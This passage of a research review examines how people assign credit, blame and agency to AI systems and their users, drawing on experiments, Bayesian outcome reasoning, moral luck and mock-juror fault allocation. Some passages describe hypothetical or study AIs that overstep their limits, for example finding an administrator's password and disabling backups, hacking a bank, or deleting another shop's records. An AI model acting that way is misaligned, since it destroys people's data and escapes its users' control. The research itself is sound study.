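### Credit and blame for people who use AI

Generative AI adds a further complication, because the person who publishes a text may have written hardly any of it. Porsdam Mann, Earp and colleagues (2023), in *Generative AI entails a credit-blame asymmetry*, argue that this person can deserve full blame for a bad result but only reduced credit for a good one. Credit requires effort, talent or sacrifice, while recklessness or negligence is enough for blame. A student who hands in an exam paper written by ChatGPT has done little to earn the grade, but someone who carelessly publishes generated errors that hurt others can't use how little work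 they did as an excuse.

If this is right, the spread of language models will lead to useful results for which no human worker can claim credit, which Porsdam Mann and colleagues call achievement gaps. People would still be responsible for the harmful results.

Porsdam Mann and colleagues' claim is about the person who uses the system, while the view that AI earns more credit than blame is about the system itself, so the two don't contradict each other. They could support each other if the credit that users lose goes to the system. Porsdam Mann and colleagues also argue about what people deserve, which doesn't show how the public judges them.

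*Credit and blame for AI–generated content* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) tested the idea on 1,802 people in the United Kingdom, the United States, China and Singapore. Participants read about Robin, who produces a blog post, skims it and puts it online. Robin uses an ordinary language model, a personalised model trained on Robin's earlier writing, or no model. The post is full of either useful information or harmful disinformation. Each participant read one version and rated how much credit or blame Robin deserved, from 0 to 100.

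| Difference in the rating of Robin, in points | UK | US | China | Singapore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Credit: ordinary model compared with none | −18.5 | −24.7 | −11.8 | no data |
| Credit: personalised compared with ordinary model | +14.3 | +17.6 | +5.1 (n.s.) | +17.6 |
| Blame: ordinary model compared with none | +11.4 | +5.5 (n.s.) | −3.1 (n.s.) | no data |
| Blame: personalised compared with ordinary model | +1.8 (n.s.) | −2.7 (n.s.) | +5.3 | +3.7 (n.s.) |

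(Differences marked "n.s." are not statistically significant. The Singapore results lack a comparison without AI because a programming error showed those participants information about language models.)

In all three countries with a full comparison, Robin received less credit for using an ordinary model than for writing the post by hand. Using the ordinary model did not significantly reduce blame in any of them, and in Britain it unexpectedly increased blame. A personalised model restored most of the lost credit in Britain and the United States, where Robin's credit did not differ significantly from the credit for writing by hand. In China, the extra blame for using a personalised model was no longer significant after the researchers adjusted for participants' experience with language models and attitudes to technology.

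In every country and condition, Robin also received more blame for the harmful post than credit for the helpful one. Earp and colleagues warn that comparing the two directly is questionable, because they measured credit and blame on different scales. The gap also appeared when Robin used no AI, so much of it may be the usual difference between how people blame and praise each other. The changes within each scale are better evidence of the asymmetry, because they compare ratings made on the same scale.

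The story also makes Robin careless in every version. Several participants explained their ratings by saying that Robin should have checked the post before publishing it. A user who had checked each sentence might have received much less blame and more credit, so the experiment doesn't show how people judge careful users.

### Unequal ratings without a change in agency

Participants rated only Robin, so their answers can't show how much agency they attributed to the language model. If Robin loses 25 points of credit, participants are unlikely to have attributed those points to the model's agency. Robin got most of the credit back when the model was personalised, yet nothing in the story suggests that a model trained on Robin's old posts plans or chooses any less than an ordinary one. Participants' comments suggest that they were asking whose work had gone into the text. As one woman in Singapore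 put it, "It's Robin's own work that the LLM [is] based on."

A gap between the credit and blame people give the machine itself is also poor evidence that outcomes change how much agency they attribute to it. Suppose people think an AI system has very little intention, and equally little after good and bad results. If blame depends mostly on intention and credit mostly on the outcome, the system will receive little blame but a fair amount of credit.

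The coefficients from Li and colleagues can illustrate this if we treat them as simple weights and score perceived intention and the outcome from 0 to 1. The value of 0.2 for the AI's perceived intention is invented.

| | Perceived intention | Blame after a bad outcome | Praise after a good outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human | 1.0 | 0.70 + 0.26 = 0.96 | 0.44 + 0.51 = 0.95 |
| AI system | 0.2 | 0.14 + 0.26 = 0.40 | 0.09 + 0.51 = 0.60 |

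The AI gets 50% more praise than blame, although people perceive its intention as the same in both cases. The exact figures are meaningless because the coefficients come from stories about people. But the pattern resembles the car experiment, in which people held the assistant far more responsible for the good outcome than for the bad one, yet still called it a tool.

This explanation also implies that the gap should shrink or reverse as machines seem more capable of intention. Longin and colleagues cite earlier research consistent with this, in which people gave more blame than praise to highly humanlike robots but not to simple computers. However, the explanation cannot account for the inverse outcome effect, because participants in the farm experiment rated blame in both seasons.

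### An experiment that could decide

To find out whether an outcome changes perceived agency, researchers would have to keep everything else about the AI the same and measure perceived agency directly. One way would be to have participants earn $20 and let an AI system invest it. The system always chooses the same gamble. Each participant approves the choice, then draws a ball from a transparent box with equal numbers of white and black balls. White doubles the money and black loses it.

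Before the draw, participants would rate how far the system can plan, how far it chose the gamble and whether it acted for reasons. They would answer the same questions after the draw, along with separate ones about cause, credit and blame. The measure of interest is

shift in agency = (after − before, among losers) − (after − before, among winners)

A positive shift would mean that people see the AI as more of an agent after a loss than after a win. Seeing the draw matters because people then know why the money was won or lost. They learn nothing new from a black ball about what the system knew or how well it chose.

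Two control groups would make the same gamble without an AI. In one, a human adviser would make the choice with the same information. In the other, a mechanical switch would always select the gamble. If ratings of the switch shift as much as ratings of the AI, the effect is not specific to AI. Another group would watch other people play, with no money at stake.

| View | Expected change in the AI's perceived agency |
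|---|---|
| Bad outcomes suggest an agent | Higher after a loss than after a win, for players and observers |
| AI earns more credit than blame | Lower after a loss than after a win, with a smaller shift for the human adviser |
| People protect themselves | Higher after a loss than after a win, but only for players |
| Knowledge, control and role matter more | No difference |

The second prediction applies only if that view is about agency. If its supporters mean only credit and blame, those ratings might change while agency stays the same, and the experiment would show this too.

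Earlier researchers have already used most of the components. Jia and colleagues assigned winning and losing at random but told players that the ranking reflected their performance. Kawai and colleagues measured agency before and after a game for money against a human, a robot and a computer, but every player got a disappointing result. Springer Nature Communities' *When success doesn't stick* describes a task in which a "computer agent" sometimes altered the feedback people received about their own estimates. People could hold the agent responsible for both good and bad feedback, but they could not be sure when it had altered it. *Whose Responsibility, Humans or Automation?* (2024) presents a simulated self-driving car for laboratory use and notes that few studies examine the people who use automation.

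The experiment would need many more participants than the treasure hunt. By a standard calculation, detecting a shift of a fifth of a standard deviation with 80% power takes about 390 people in each of two groups, and comparing that shift between an AI and a human takes about twice as many per group. Collecting ratings before the draw as well as after it would reduce these numbers, but people who are asked the same questions twice may repeat their first answers, so some participants should rate the system only after the draw.

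If agency ratings were the same after wins and losses, that result might not apply outside the laboratory. People there rarely see a random draw decide the outcome, and they may take a loss as a sign that the system misunderstood or ignored the odds. Researchers could test this by adding a version that announces the result without showing the draw or the odds. If ratings differ between wins and losses only in that version, people are using the outcome to guess what the system knew and chose.

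## When it is reasonable to revise a judgement of agency after the outcome

Whether it is a mistake to use an outcome to infer what a system knew and chose depends on what else the observer knows. An observer who watches a robot fail to open a door learns something about the robot, but if they can see that a coin toss decided the result, they learn only how the coin landed.

### Judging a decision by its luck

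Most of the evidence that outcome effects can be mistakes comes from judgements of people. In Baron and Hershey's *Outcome Bias in Decision Evaluation* (1988), 20 students rated fifteen medical decisions on a scale from −3 (incorrect and inexcusable) to 3 (clearly correct). In one of them, a physician goes ahead with a bypass operation that would relieve a man's chest pain and lengthen his life, but that kills 8% of patients. The students gave this decision 0.85 on average when the operation succeeded and −0.05 when the man died, although the physician took the same risk both times. The researchers later asked eight of the students whether the outcome should count, and seven said no, even though all seven had shown the bias.

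A death on the operating table might also raise doubts about the surgeon's skill. To address this, Baron and Hershey told participants in a later experiment that the physician who makes the decision never operates and knows nothing the participants don't. Participants still rated the physician's future competence 3.4 points lower, out of 100, after a bad outcome. This result is the most relevant to agency because competence is a lasting capacity, not a feature of one decision.

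People can even prefer the worse decision-maker when that person's choices happen to turn out well. In another experiment, 111 students imagined that a classmate was choosing between two decks of cards for both of them. Each would get $20 for a red card and nothing for a black one. One deck was half red, and the other was a "mystery deck" with an unknown share of red cards. In one condition, the classmate drew from the mystery deck and then switched to the half-red deck. Switching makes sense after a black card, which is a sign that the mystery deck contains few red ones, but not after a red card. Yet of the 29 participants whose classmate won both times, 13 became more willing to let the classmate choose for them again and 1 became less willing. Of the 29 whose classmate lost both times, 3 became more willing and 12 less.

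Aiyer, Kam and colleagues repeated the bypass story with 692 people, each of whom read only one ending (*Outcomes Affect Evaluations of Decision Quality*, 2023). They found a larger effect, with average ratings of 1.78 after success and 0.68 after failure. But unlike the students, few of these participants said that they should ignore the outcome. Only 44 did, and even those 44 rated successful decisions higher. Many people apparently don't regard an outcome effect as a mistake.

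Participants also held the decision-maker more responsible after a success than after a failure (6.01 versus 5.51 out of 7). This is further evidence that the much larger gap for the driving assistant need not reflect a special attitude to machines.

Part of the problem is hindsight bias, the tendency to think an event was more predictable than it was. Kneer and Skoczeń studied it in *Outcome effects, moral luck and the hindsight bias*, which reports ten experiments with 2,043 people. In one story, a strawberry farmer spends her flood-protection budget on new kitchens for her workers. In one ending, the river stays low; in the other, an unforeseen downpour floods the lodgings and kills a worker and his two children. Compared with people who read the first ending, those who read about the deaths thought a flood had been more likely beforehand, that the farmer should have known of the risk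 and that she deserved more blame. Asking participants to estimate the risk before they learned the ending reduced these differences somewhat, but giving them an expert's statement of the actual risk worked best.

Hindsight bias could make an AI system look more like an agent after an accident, because observers may conclude that it must have seen the danger coming. In the original farm experiment, however, a bad outcome lowered ratings of what the robot knew, if it changed them at all.

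### When a result is evidence

Baron and Hershey accept that outcomes can be relevant. They distinguish actor information, which only the decision-maker had, from information the judge also has. If the judge knows only the result, a space-shuttle accident is a reasonable sign of bad decisions. Similarly, drawing cards from a deck of unknown composition teaches people something about the deck, but they learn nothing if they already know that half the cards are red and put each card back.

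To most users, an AI system is more like the mystery deck, because they can't see how it works. Suppose that an observer thinks there is a probability of 0.4 that a system plans, and gives it a task at which planning helps. The system has a 0.8 chance of success if it plans and 0.5 if it does not. Out of 100 such systems, 40 would plan and 60 would not. Of the 40 planners, 32 would succeed, as would 30 of the others. So a success should raise the observer's belief:

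P(plans | success) = 32 / (32 + 30) ≈ 0.52

The remaining 8 planners and 30 non-planners would fail, so a failure should lower it:

P(plans | failure) = 8 / (8 + 30) ≈ 0.21

An observer who revises the belief in this way shows an outcome effect of about −0.31 without making a mistake. The effect's size and direction depend on the two chances of success. At a task such as adding up a column of figures, a simple machine does as well as a planner, so neither success nor failure should change the belief.

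Lawyers face the same question when they offer an outcome as evidence of earlier conduct. *Hindsight Evidence*, a law review article about American courts, proposes a similar condition for treating the outcome as relevant. The facts one side alleges must be more likely to produce the outcome than those the other side alleges.

### Why success and failure can't both count in favour

Before the task, the observer expects success with probability 0.62 and failure with probability 0.38. The two later beliefs, weighted by these probabilities, average back to the starting point:

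0.62 × 0.516 + 0.38 × 0.211 ≈ 0.40

This is no coincidence. For any belief H, with S for success and F for failure,

P(H) = P(S) × P(H | S) + P(F) × P(H | F)

The probability of a hypothesis H is the probability that H is true and the system succeeds, plus the probability that H is true and the system fails. The present belief in H is therefore an average of the beliefs one would hold after success and after failure, weighted by how likely each outcome is. An average can't be lower than both of its parts, so if success would raise the belief, failure must lower it. The same rule applies to ratings on a scale, such as an estimate of how well a system plans.

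The essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence* uses witch trials to illustrate the error of treating opposite outcomes as proof of the same belief. If an accused woman fled, her accusers took it as proof of guilt. If she stayed, they also took it as proof, because they concluded that the devil had detained her. A confessor named Spee could see the error because he met both women who had fled and women who had stayed. A chatbot user makes the same error by treating both a clever answer and a wrong one as proof that the chatbot thinks for itself. If either answer would strengthen the belief, the user should have held it more strongly before asking.

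The two changes need not be equally large. As the Alignment Forum's *Conservation of Expected Evidence* explains, a small chance of strong evidence in one direction must balance a large chance of weak evidence in the other. Epley's driver, who sees a mind only in a car that won't start, is therefore not very inconsistent. If the car starts on 99 mornings out of 100, each start should lower the driver's belief that it has a mind only very slightly. The weak point in this reasoning is the assumption that a car with a mind would fail to start more often than one without.

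Researchers can't detect a violation of the rule just by comparing group averages. Two people might both start at 0.4. One gives the system a one-in-ten chance of success and would move to 0.90 after a success and 0.34 after a failure. The other gives it a one-in-ten chance of failure and would move to 0.34 after a success and 0.90 after a failure. Both obey the rule, yet their average rises to 0.62 whichever result they see. To find out whether anyone is inconsistent, researchers would have to ask each person what they expect and how they would respond to each result.

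### Failures that take skill

The figure of 0.21 does not distinguish between kinds of failure. A system can fail by doing its task badly or by skilfully breaching its instructions, and a skilful breach is hard to carry out without planning. The table divides the failures of 1,000 systems into these two kinds. The split is invented, but the totals match the earlier example.

| Result | Systems that plan | Systems that don't | Belief that a system with this result plans |
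|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 320 | 300 | 0.52 |
| Skilful breach | 60 | 6 | 0.91 |
| Bungled task | 20 | 294 | 0.06 |

An observer who sees a skilful breach should now be much more confident that the system plans than one who sees a success. The three beliefs, weighted by how often each result occurs, still average 0.4, so this doesn't violate the rule. To keep that average, an observer who sees no breach should become slightly less confident (0.36, or 340 out of 934).

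The view that bad outcomes make people see an agent can thus describe a reasonable response to some failures. The bank hack in Carro and Lagnado's story gives readers good reason to think that the AI can plan. An assistant that deletes a customer database with one wrong command has probably bungled its task. If it first found an administrator's password and switched off the backups, planning becomes a much better explanation. The customer loses the same data either way, so the harm isn't what justifies the change. (A skilful breach may also make a system less trustworthy, which is a matter for the section on trust.)

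### The luck test

If two cases differ only by chance, the judgement of agency should be the same in both. In the investment game proposed earlier, the probability of drawing a losing black ball is 0.5 whether or not the system that chose the gamble can plan. If 40 out of 100 systems can plan, then on average 20 planners and 30 non-planners would lose, so the proportion of planners among the losers is still 0.4.

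This luck test applies only when the system did the same thing in both cases and the observer knows that chance made the difference. It applies to the farm experiment, because only the weather differed. Readers may reasonably doubt that any robot can know about groundwater, whatever the story tells them, but they should doubt it equally in both seasons. The test does not apply to the videos in which one robot drops a toy giraffe and another throws it away, because the robots behaved differently. It also can't be applied to a real accident until someone has found the cause.

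Chance can also operate inside a system. Language models usually choose their words partly at random, so the same model may solve a problem on one attempt and fail on the next. A new user learns something about the model from each attempt, as from each card drawn from the mystery deck. A developer who has run the model on the problem ten thousand times already knows how often it succeeds, so one more failure should hardly change the developer's opinion.

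The philosopher Bernard Williams's essay "Moral Luck" helps to identify the relevant kind of luck. Williams imagines a painter, loosely based on Gauguin, who abandons people with claims on him in order to paint in Tahiti. An injury on the way there would end the project without showing that the painter had been wrong about himself. Only his failure as a painter could show that, or in Williams's words, "not just that it failed, but that he failed". Similarly, a power cut that stops a program halfway through a proof ends the task but is no evidence about the program.

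An observer can apply the test by imagining the opposite result and asking whether the verdict would change. Baron and Hershey similarly recommend analysing a decision again from the decision-maker's point of view at the time. Imagining the opposite result may not be enough, since the students in their first experiment rated both endings of each story and still rated the successes higher. A later section discusses what kinds of criteria could pass the test.

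### Moral luck

One objection is that people seem to be right to judge some acts by their results. *Moral Luck* (Nagel, 1979) gives the example of a lorry driver who has neglected to have his brakes checked. He will blame himself only slightly if nothing happens, but if a child runs into the road and he can't stop in time, he will blame himself for the death, although he was no more negligent and had no control over the child. The law also punishes attempted murder less than murder, even if the victim survived only because a bird flew into the path of the bullet.

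These judgements conflict with the Control Principle, which says that people can be morally assessed only for what depends on factors under their control. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Luck* calls the principle intuitively compelling. Nagel finds both the principle and the judgements hard to give up and offers no solution.

Thomas Nagel has an answer to the suggestion that judgements which depend on the outcome are just emotional reactions to bad news. A parent who has left a baby in a running bath already knows, while rushing upstairs, that they have done something awful if the baby has drowned and have merely been careless if not. Hindsight bias can't explain these judgements, because the parent can make both before knowing the result.

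Kneer and Machery, in *No luck for moral luck*, tested a similar story. People who read only one version judged a mother more harshly when her unattended son drowned than when he came to no harm. But when 95 other people read both versions, the vast majority considered the two mothers equally blameworthy. Kneer and Machery conclude that the philosophical puzzle does not arise, because people who compare the cases don't judge the mothers differently. Their results weaken Nagel's appeal to ordinary opinion, but they can't settle whether what most people think on reflection is right.

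Some philosophers also argue against moral luck. In *Moral Responsibility and "Moral Luck"*, Rosebury (1995) argues that moral responsibility includes finding out what one needs to know, and that this explains the supposed examples of moral luck without appealing to luck.

Outcomes affect punishment more than they affect blame. In the flood experiment, perceived risk and negligence explained most of the outcome's effect on blame but only about a third of its effect on punishment. Nobes and Panagiotaki found that the outcome had a strong direct effect on punishment in a story about someone who confronts a suspected intruder. Baron and Hershey give two practical reasons for this. It is often hard to discover what someone knew, so the severity of the harm serves as a clue to negligence, and a general rule of punishing worse harm more severely may set clearer precedents.

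Even if Nagel is right that blame depends partly on results, it doesn't follow that agency does. He suggests that in cases of negligence and attempt, culpability seems to correspond to mental fault multiplied by the seriousness of the outcome. A worse outcome can increase blame but can't create it, because the product is zero when there is no fault. An observer must therefore decide that a robot is capable of fault before judging that a bad outcome makes it more blameworthy. Moral luck might justify blaming the robot more after people fall ill, but it wouldn't justify concluding that the robot had planned more carefully.

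Intentionality is less straightforward, because some descriptions of an act include its result. For example, nobody can intentionally kill a person who survives. Similarly, participants in the rainy-season version of the farm story may have hesitated to agree that the robot "intentionally polluted the groundwater" simply because so little pollution occurred. Asking what the robot was trying to do, or which risks it accepted, would avoid this problem.

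### Blame as a diagnostic signal

In a PNAS opinion article, *Learn from the blame game when AI causes harm*, Killoran and Park (2026) argue that blaming an AI system might be useful even if the system isn't really an agent. They hold that AI systems lack the moral agency that responsibility requires, and they warn that institutions can escape scrutiny by claiming that "the algorithm made the decision". But they object to dismissing public blame of AI as scapegoating, because they think it can lead investigators to the designers, companies and users who produced the harm.

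| Kind of blame | Example | What it may reveal |
|---|---|---|
| Ignorance | "I don't know how it works" | The system is not transparent enough |
| Diminished control | "I couldn't change what it decided" | The design has taken too much authority from people |
| Condemnation | "the system put lives at risk" | The design, training or use of the system allowed a breach of shared norms |

The article's main example is a lawsuit against the American health insurer UnitedHealth. In 2023, families of patients who had died alleged that an algorithm called nH Predict had denied care that physicians had approved, and that the company knew the algorithm had a 90% error rate. UnitedHealth denies wrongdoing and says human reviewers made every coverage decision. The case was still in progress when the article appeared in April 2026.

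Killoran and Park present no new data, so they have not shown that the three kinds of blame correspond to three kinds of failure. A complaint is evidence of a failure only if people are more likely to make it when that failure has occurred. "I don't know how it works" is weak evidence, because most users could say it about any AI system, including one that works perfectly. "I couldn't change what it decided" is more useful, because an investigator can check whether the user had a way to intervene.

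The content of complaints is a better guide for an investigator than the amount of blame. People blamed the farmer more after a flood that nobody saw coming, so an investigator who followed the blame would spend too much time on bad luck and miss equally dangerous systems that had not yet hurt anyone. Blame may also fall on the wrong party. The loan studies in *AI-Induced Human Responsibility (AIHR) in AI-Human teams* suggest that a faulty system could lead people to complain about its human operator. People can also blame the AI rather than the humans behind it. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* describes an experiment based on publicised AI failures, in which a moral violation led people to see more wrong in the AI but not in the organisation, programmers or users behind it.

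Some evidence also supports the proposal. The blame that Carro and Lagnado's participants gave the AI depended on whether it had chosen the hack itself, so blame carries some information about who made the choice. But those participants had read exactly what happened. A family that receives a letter denying care can't tell whether an algorithm or a human reviewer made the decision, which is what UnitedHealth and its opponents dispute. Many complaints from such families would be a good reason to examine the company's records, but could not replace those records.

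Researchers could test the idea on past incidents with known causes. One group would sort the public complaints into the three categories without knowing the cause, and another would check whether the categories predicted it. The sample should include near misses, since otherwise the researchers could not tell whether people were responding to a fault in the system or only to the harm.

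## Who is blamed when people blame the machine

An AI system can't pay damages or lose its job, so blaming one leaves open which person or company should answer for the harm. Two influential accounts warn of opposite mistakes: finding no human to hold responsible, and blaming whichever human was closest to the machine, even if that person could hardly have prevented the accident.

### The responsibility gap

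*The responsibility gap* (Matthias, 2004) starts from the principle that people are responsible only for what they control, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The operator of an ordinary machine knows from the manual what it will do, and so is responsible for the consequences of using it. If the machine does something else, the manufacturer is responsible. For example, someone who burns down the house with a normal candle is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

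A machine that keeps learning after it is sold may stop behaving as the manual describes. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office building by trial and error. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer could not have predicted this, because the lift had changed its own settings. Better engineering could not have removed all such errors either, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make some. Matthias concludes that nobody has enough control over such machines to take responsibility for everything they do, and calls the result a responsibility gap.

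The argument is more convincing for a single failure than for a type of failure. A manufacturer that can't predict which passenger its lift will strand can still predict that it will strand some. Matthias accepts in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling such lifts without a proper warning, but treats this as a separate issue. It is the main issue for many AI products. A company that releases an assistant able to delete files doesn't know whose files it will delete by accident, but it can foresee that kind of accident and make the assistant ask before deleting anything.

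Matthias considers it unjust to blame people for things they couldn't control. If the public reasons the same way, we would expect people to blame the humans behind a machine less when the machine seems to act more independently.

### The moral crumple zone

*Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes the opposite reaction, in which a human operator is blamed for a failure they had only limited power to prevent, and the technology keeps its good reputation. The term refers to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the driver.

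One of her examples is the crash of Air France Flight 447 in 2009. Ice blocked the plane's airspeed sensors and the autopilot disconnected. Two of the three pilots had spent most of their flying hours in aircraft that they monitored more than they flew by hand. One of them raised the nose when he should have lowered it, and within four and a half minutes the plane hit the Atlantic, killing all 228 people on board. American news reports focused on the pilots' mistakes. CNN did not mention until the second half of its story that Airbus knew about the icing problem and had begun to replace the sensors.

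Elish argues that the rules made blaming the pilots almost inevitable. Regulators consider an autopilot to be working correctly if it gives the pilot a specified amount of time to take over. By that standard the autopilot had not failed, so the failure could only be the pilots'.

After a self-driving Uber car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018, the local police chief suspected that Uber was not at fault and would not rule out charges against the safety driver. Federal investigators later reported that the software had failed to recognise the pedestrian. Uber's system had also disabled the car's built-in emergency braking, which would probably have stopped the car in time.

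Operators don't always take the blame. In the 1980s a radiation therapy machine called the Therac-25 gave several patients massive overdoses, and the press blamed the computer. Elish points out that the technicians couldn't see the malfunction, and that months of inquiries had found the manufacturer at fault before the accidents became public. She therefore expects operators to become moral crumple zones mainly when an accident makes the news before anyone has established the cause.

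Elish's evidence is a handful of famous accidents and the press coverage of them. The pilots did make a serious mistake, as she acknowledges, and a case study can't measure how far the blame exceeded what they deserved. Both errors can also occur together if the person at the controls gets too much blame and the manufacturer escapes it because its product seemed to act alone.

### Sharing a car with a machine

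Awad, Levine and colleagues (2020) studied this kind of accident in *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes*. Participants read about a car that kills a pedestrian. The car has a main driver and a backup driver who is supposed to correct the main driver's errors, and either can be a human or a machine. In the key version, the main driver heads for the pedestrian and the backup does nothing, so both make a mistake. Participants then rated the human and the machine from 0 to 100. In some versions they rated the car's manufacturer instead of the car.

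| Study | Participants | Story | Extra blame for the human, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 786 | Short description | 16.9 |
| 2 | 382 | Short description | 17.5 |
| 3 | 389 | Choice between killing one pedestrian and killing five | 3.6 |
| 4 | 375 | Imitation news article | 10.7 |
| 5 | 2,000 | Imitation news article | 2.6 |

(The first three studies combined blame with causal responsibility. The participant numbers for the second and third cover only cars with both a human and a machine driver.)

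People blamed the human more in all five studies, but the difference varied widely. The fifth study, the only one with a nationally representative sample, found the smallest difference, which would hardly matter in practice. The effect seems real, but the early studies probably exaggerate its strength among the general public.

Participants also blamed the machine less when it shared the car with a human. In the first study, the machine's blame score was 68 when it shared the car with another machine, 57 when it was the main driver with a human backup, and 53 when it was the backup to a human, although it did the same thing each time. When only the backup driver made a mistake, by swerving into a pedestrian the car would otherwise have missed, participants blamed the backup driver, with no reliable difference between human and machine.

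People also seem to have had few doubts about blaming someone when no human was driving. In the second study, the fully automated car or its manufacturer scored 76. Matthias may still be right that blaming the manufacturer is sometimes unfair.

A moral crumple zone requires an operator with limited control, but the human in these stories had the same chance to save the pedestrian as the machine, so the results don't quite fit. *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes* reports a closer test, in which participants put most of the blame on the driver even though they recognised that the automation had made the driver less able to avoid the crash. In the loan studies, people also held a human more responsible when the human's teammate was an AI. Together, these results suggest that the crumple zone is a more common error than the gap when a human shares the task.

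### Seeing a mind in the AI

A company might be blamed less if people think its AI has a mind. In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, the psychologist Minjoo Joo tested this with stories based on real incidents, such as a photo app that labelled Black people as gorillas. In the first of three studies, 180 people divided 100% of the responsibility among the AI, its programmer, the company and the government. For each extra point of perceived mind on a scale from 1 to 7, the AI's share rose by 3.8 percentage points and the company's fell by about 3.

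Perceived experience predicted the AI's share of the blame more strongly than perceived agency did (4.1 points against 1.0). This is surprising if people blame an AI because they think it can plan and choose. Because the result was only a correlation, Joo's second study varied how much of a mind the AI seemed to have. Some participants read that the vaccine-distribution AI was a tall 30-year-old called Tay who enjoyed hiking and had a dog. They blamed the AI more than participants who did not read this description, but they did not blame the company significantly less.

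The second study used separate ratings for each party. In the third, with 101 participants, Joo went back to having people divide 100% among the parties, and the company's share fell again. But this fall and the rise in the AI's share were significant only in one-tailed tests (p = .045 and .04), which count only a difference in the predicted direction. Neither would be significant in the usual two-tailed test.

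The company's advantage may therefore come from how the questionnaire measures blame. When shares must add up to 100, blaming the AI more means blaming someone else less, but people who rate each party separately don't have to make that trade-off. Even when the AI seemed to have a mind, participants blamed the company more.

### Mock jurors

American juries also often divide fault in percentages, so how people divide blame matters outside the laboratory. But juries can't assign fault to an AI system because it isn't a legal person. A juror who blames the AI must decide where to assign that blame instead.

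Nguyen, Xu and colleagues studied these decisions in *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (November 2026). They asked 199 Americans with university degrees to act as mock jurors. Each answered questions about two of four stories, all involving an accident that cost the victim $100,000, which produced 398 records of one person's answers about one story.

| Story | What happened | Records that gave the AI some fault |
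|---|---|---|
| Fake kidnapping | A fan clones an influencer's voice with an AI tool and other software, and a scammer uses one of the recordings to trick her husband into paying a ransom | 15.6% |
| Weight-loss plan | A man with a kidney condition ignores an AI's advice to see a doctor, follows its diet and adds a fast that a friend suggested | 9.5% |
| Leaked manuscript | An editor uploads an author's unpublished novel to an AI, which later reproduces parts of it for strangers | 39.6% |
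| Data loss | An AI that a restaurant owner has asked to fix a slow website deletes another shop's records from their shared server | 37.1% |

The researchers first taught participants a simplified legal definition of fault. A party was at fault if it did not take reasonable care, if such care would probably have prevented the harm, and if the harm was foreseeable. Participants then divided the fault between the victim, the user, the deployer (the company that developed and ran the AI) and the AI itself.

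Of the 190 participants who passed the comprehension checks for both stories, 69 (36%) gave the AI some fault at least once. Some focused on what the AI had done by itself. One gave it 65% of the fault for deleting data "without checking with anyone first". Another gave it only 20% for reproducing the manuscript, because "it is up to the deployer to teach it that".

People who saw more agency in AI blamed it hardly any more than others did. At the end of the survey, participants rated how well the AI systems they used in daily life could plan and control themselves. The correlation between these ratings and the fault they gave the AI was only 0.12, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.02 to 0.25. The correlation between ratings of experience and fault was 0.11. But someone can doubt that their own chatbot can plan or control itself and still believe that the AI in the story chose to delete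 the files. Joo asked about the AI in the story and found a clearer link between agency and blame.

### Following the AI's share of the fault

Next, Nguyen and colleagues told participants that the AI could not bear legal fault, and participants divided the fault again without it. The researchers call it blame leakage when the AI's share moves to the user or victim instead of the deployer. They measured it in two ways, each based on a different expectation of how people would redistribute that share.

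In their first answers about the leaked manuscript, participants P167, P099 and P033 each assigned 10% of the fault to the author, 40% to the deployer, 35% to the editor and 15% to the AI.

The absolute measure expects the deployer to take over the AI's whole share. That would leave the author at 10% and the editor at 35%, and raise the deployer to 55%. Any combined increase for the author and editor is leakage:

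absolute leakage = (V₂ − V₁) + (U₂ − U₁)

Here V and U are the shares of the victim and the user, and the small numbers mark the first and second answers.

The proportional measure expects the author, deployer and editor to keep the same shares relative to one another. Together they had 85% at first, so multiplying each share by 100/85 brings the total back to 100%. The expected shares are then 11.8% for the author, 47.1% for the deployer and 41.2% for the editor. If the AI's first share was *a*, then

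proportional leakage = (V₂ + U₂) − (V₁ + U₁) × 100 / (100 − *a*)

| Participant | Author | Deployer | Editor | Absolute leakage | Proportional leakage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| P167 | 10 | 55 | 35 | 0 | −7.9 |
| P099 | 12 | 47 | 41 | 8 | 0.1 |
| P033 | 25 | 30 | 45 | 25 | 17.1 |

When the AI was taken out of the case, P167 gave its whole share of the blame to the deployer, which is more than proportional rescaling would have. P099 just rescaled the first answer, apart from rounding. P033 gave the deployer none of the AI's share and also cut the deployer's own share from 40% to 30%, which made the company that built the AI look less at fault.

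In the experiment, 97 records gave the AI some fault. By the absolute measure, blame leaked in 71 of them (73%): to the user in 31, to the victim in 23 and to both in 17. For the proportional measure, the researchers excluded two records that gave the AI all the fault, and blame leaked in 26 of the remaining 95 (27%). They ignored very small changes in both counts.

The 73% figure is the right one if a company should answer for its AI as an employer does for an employee. Nguyen and colleagues use this standard as a reference point but don't commit to it. But P099 rescaled the humans' shares, much as American courts usually do with the share of a defendant who can't pay. Someone who does this hasn't changed their opinion of how the humans compare, so the 27% figure is better evidence that removing the AI made people judge the others differently.

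Even that figure may include changes of mind that have nothing to do with AI. To test this, a control group could have judged the same stories with a bankrupt human contractor in place of the AI, then divided the fault again without the contractor. If just as much blame had leaked, the effect would not be specific to machines. Some leakage may also be reasonable, because about a quarter of the records that blamed the AI come from the kidnapping and weight-loss stories, which the researchers wrote so that the deployer had not helped to cause the harm.

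The shift of blame to the user fits the idea of a moral crumple zone, because the user was operating the AI. The shift to the victim fits less well, though Elish does extend the idea to drivers who run into a self-driving car. The experiment couldn't have detected a responsibility gap, because participants had to assign shares of fault that added up to 100%, leaving none unassigned.

### What leakage can cost

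In many American courts, each percentage point of fault assigned to a victim reduces the compensation by 1%. P033 raised the author's share from 10% to 25%, which would have cost him $15,000. Shifting blame to the user can also hurt the victim if each defendant pays only their own share and the user has no money.

In the last phase, participants learned how their percentages would translate into money, and a calculator showed them the amounts as they typed. Some learned a rule with a sharp threshold, such as one that gives a victim nothing at 50% fault or more. They moved a percentage across the threshold in only 10 of 258 records, compared with 3 of 131 records from participants who had not heard of such a rule. One person lowered the victim's fault from 50% to 49% but gave essentially the same explanation. Seeing the cost to the victim therefore seems unlikely to make many jurors reconsider,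 although the count leaves out changes that didn't cross a threshold.

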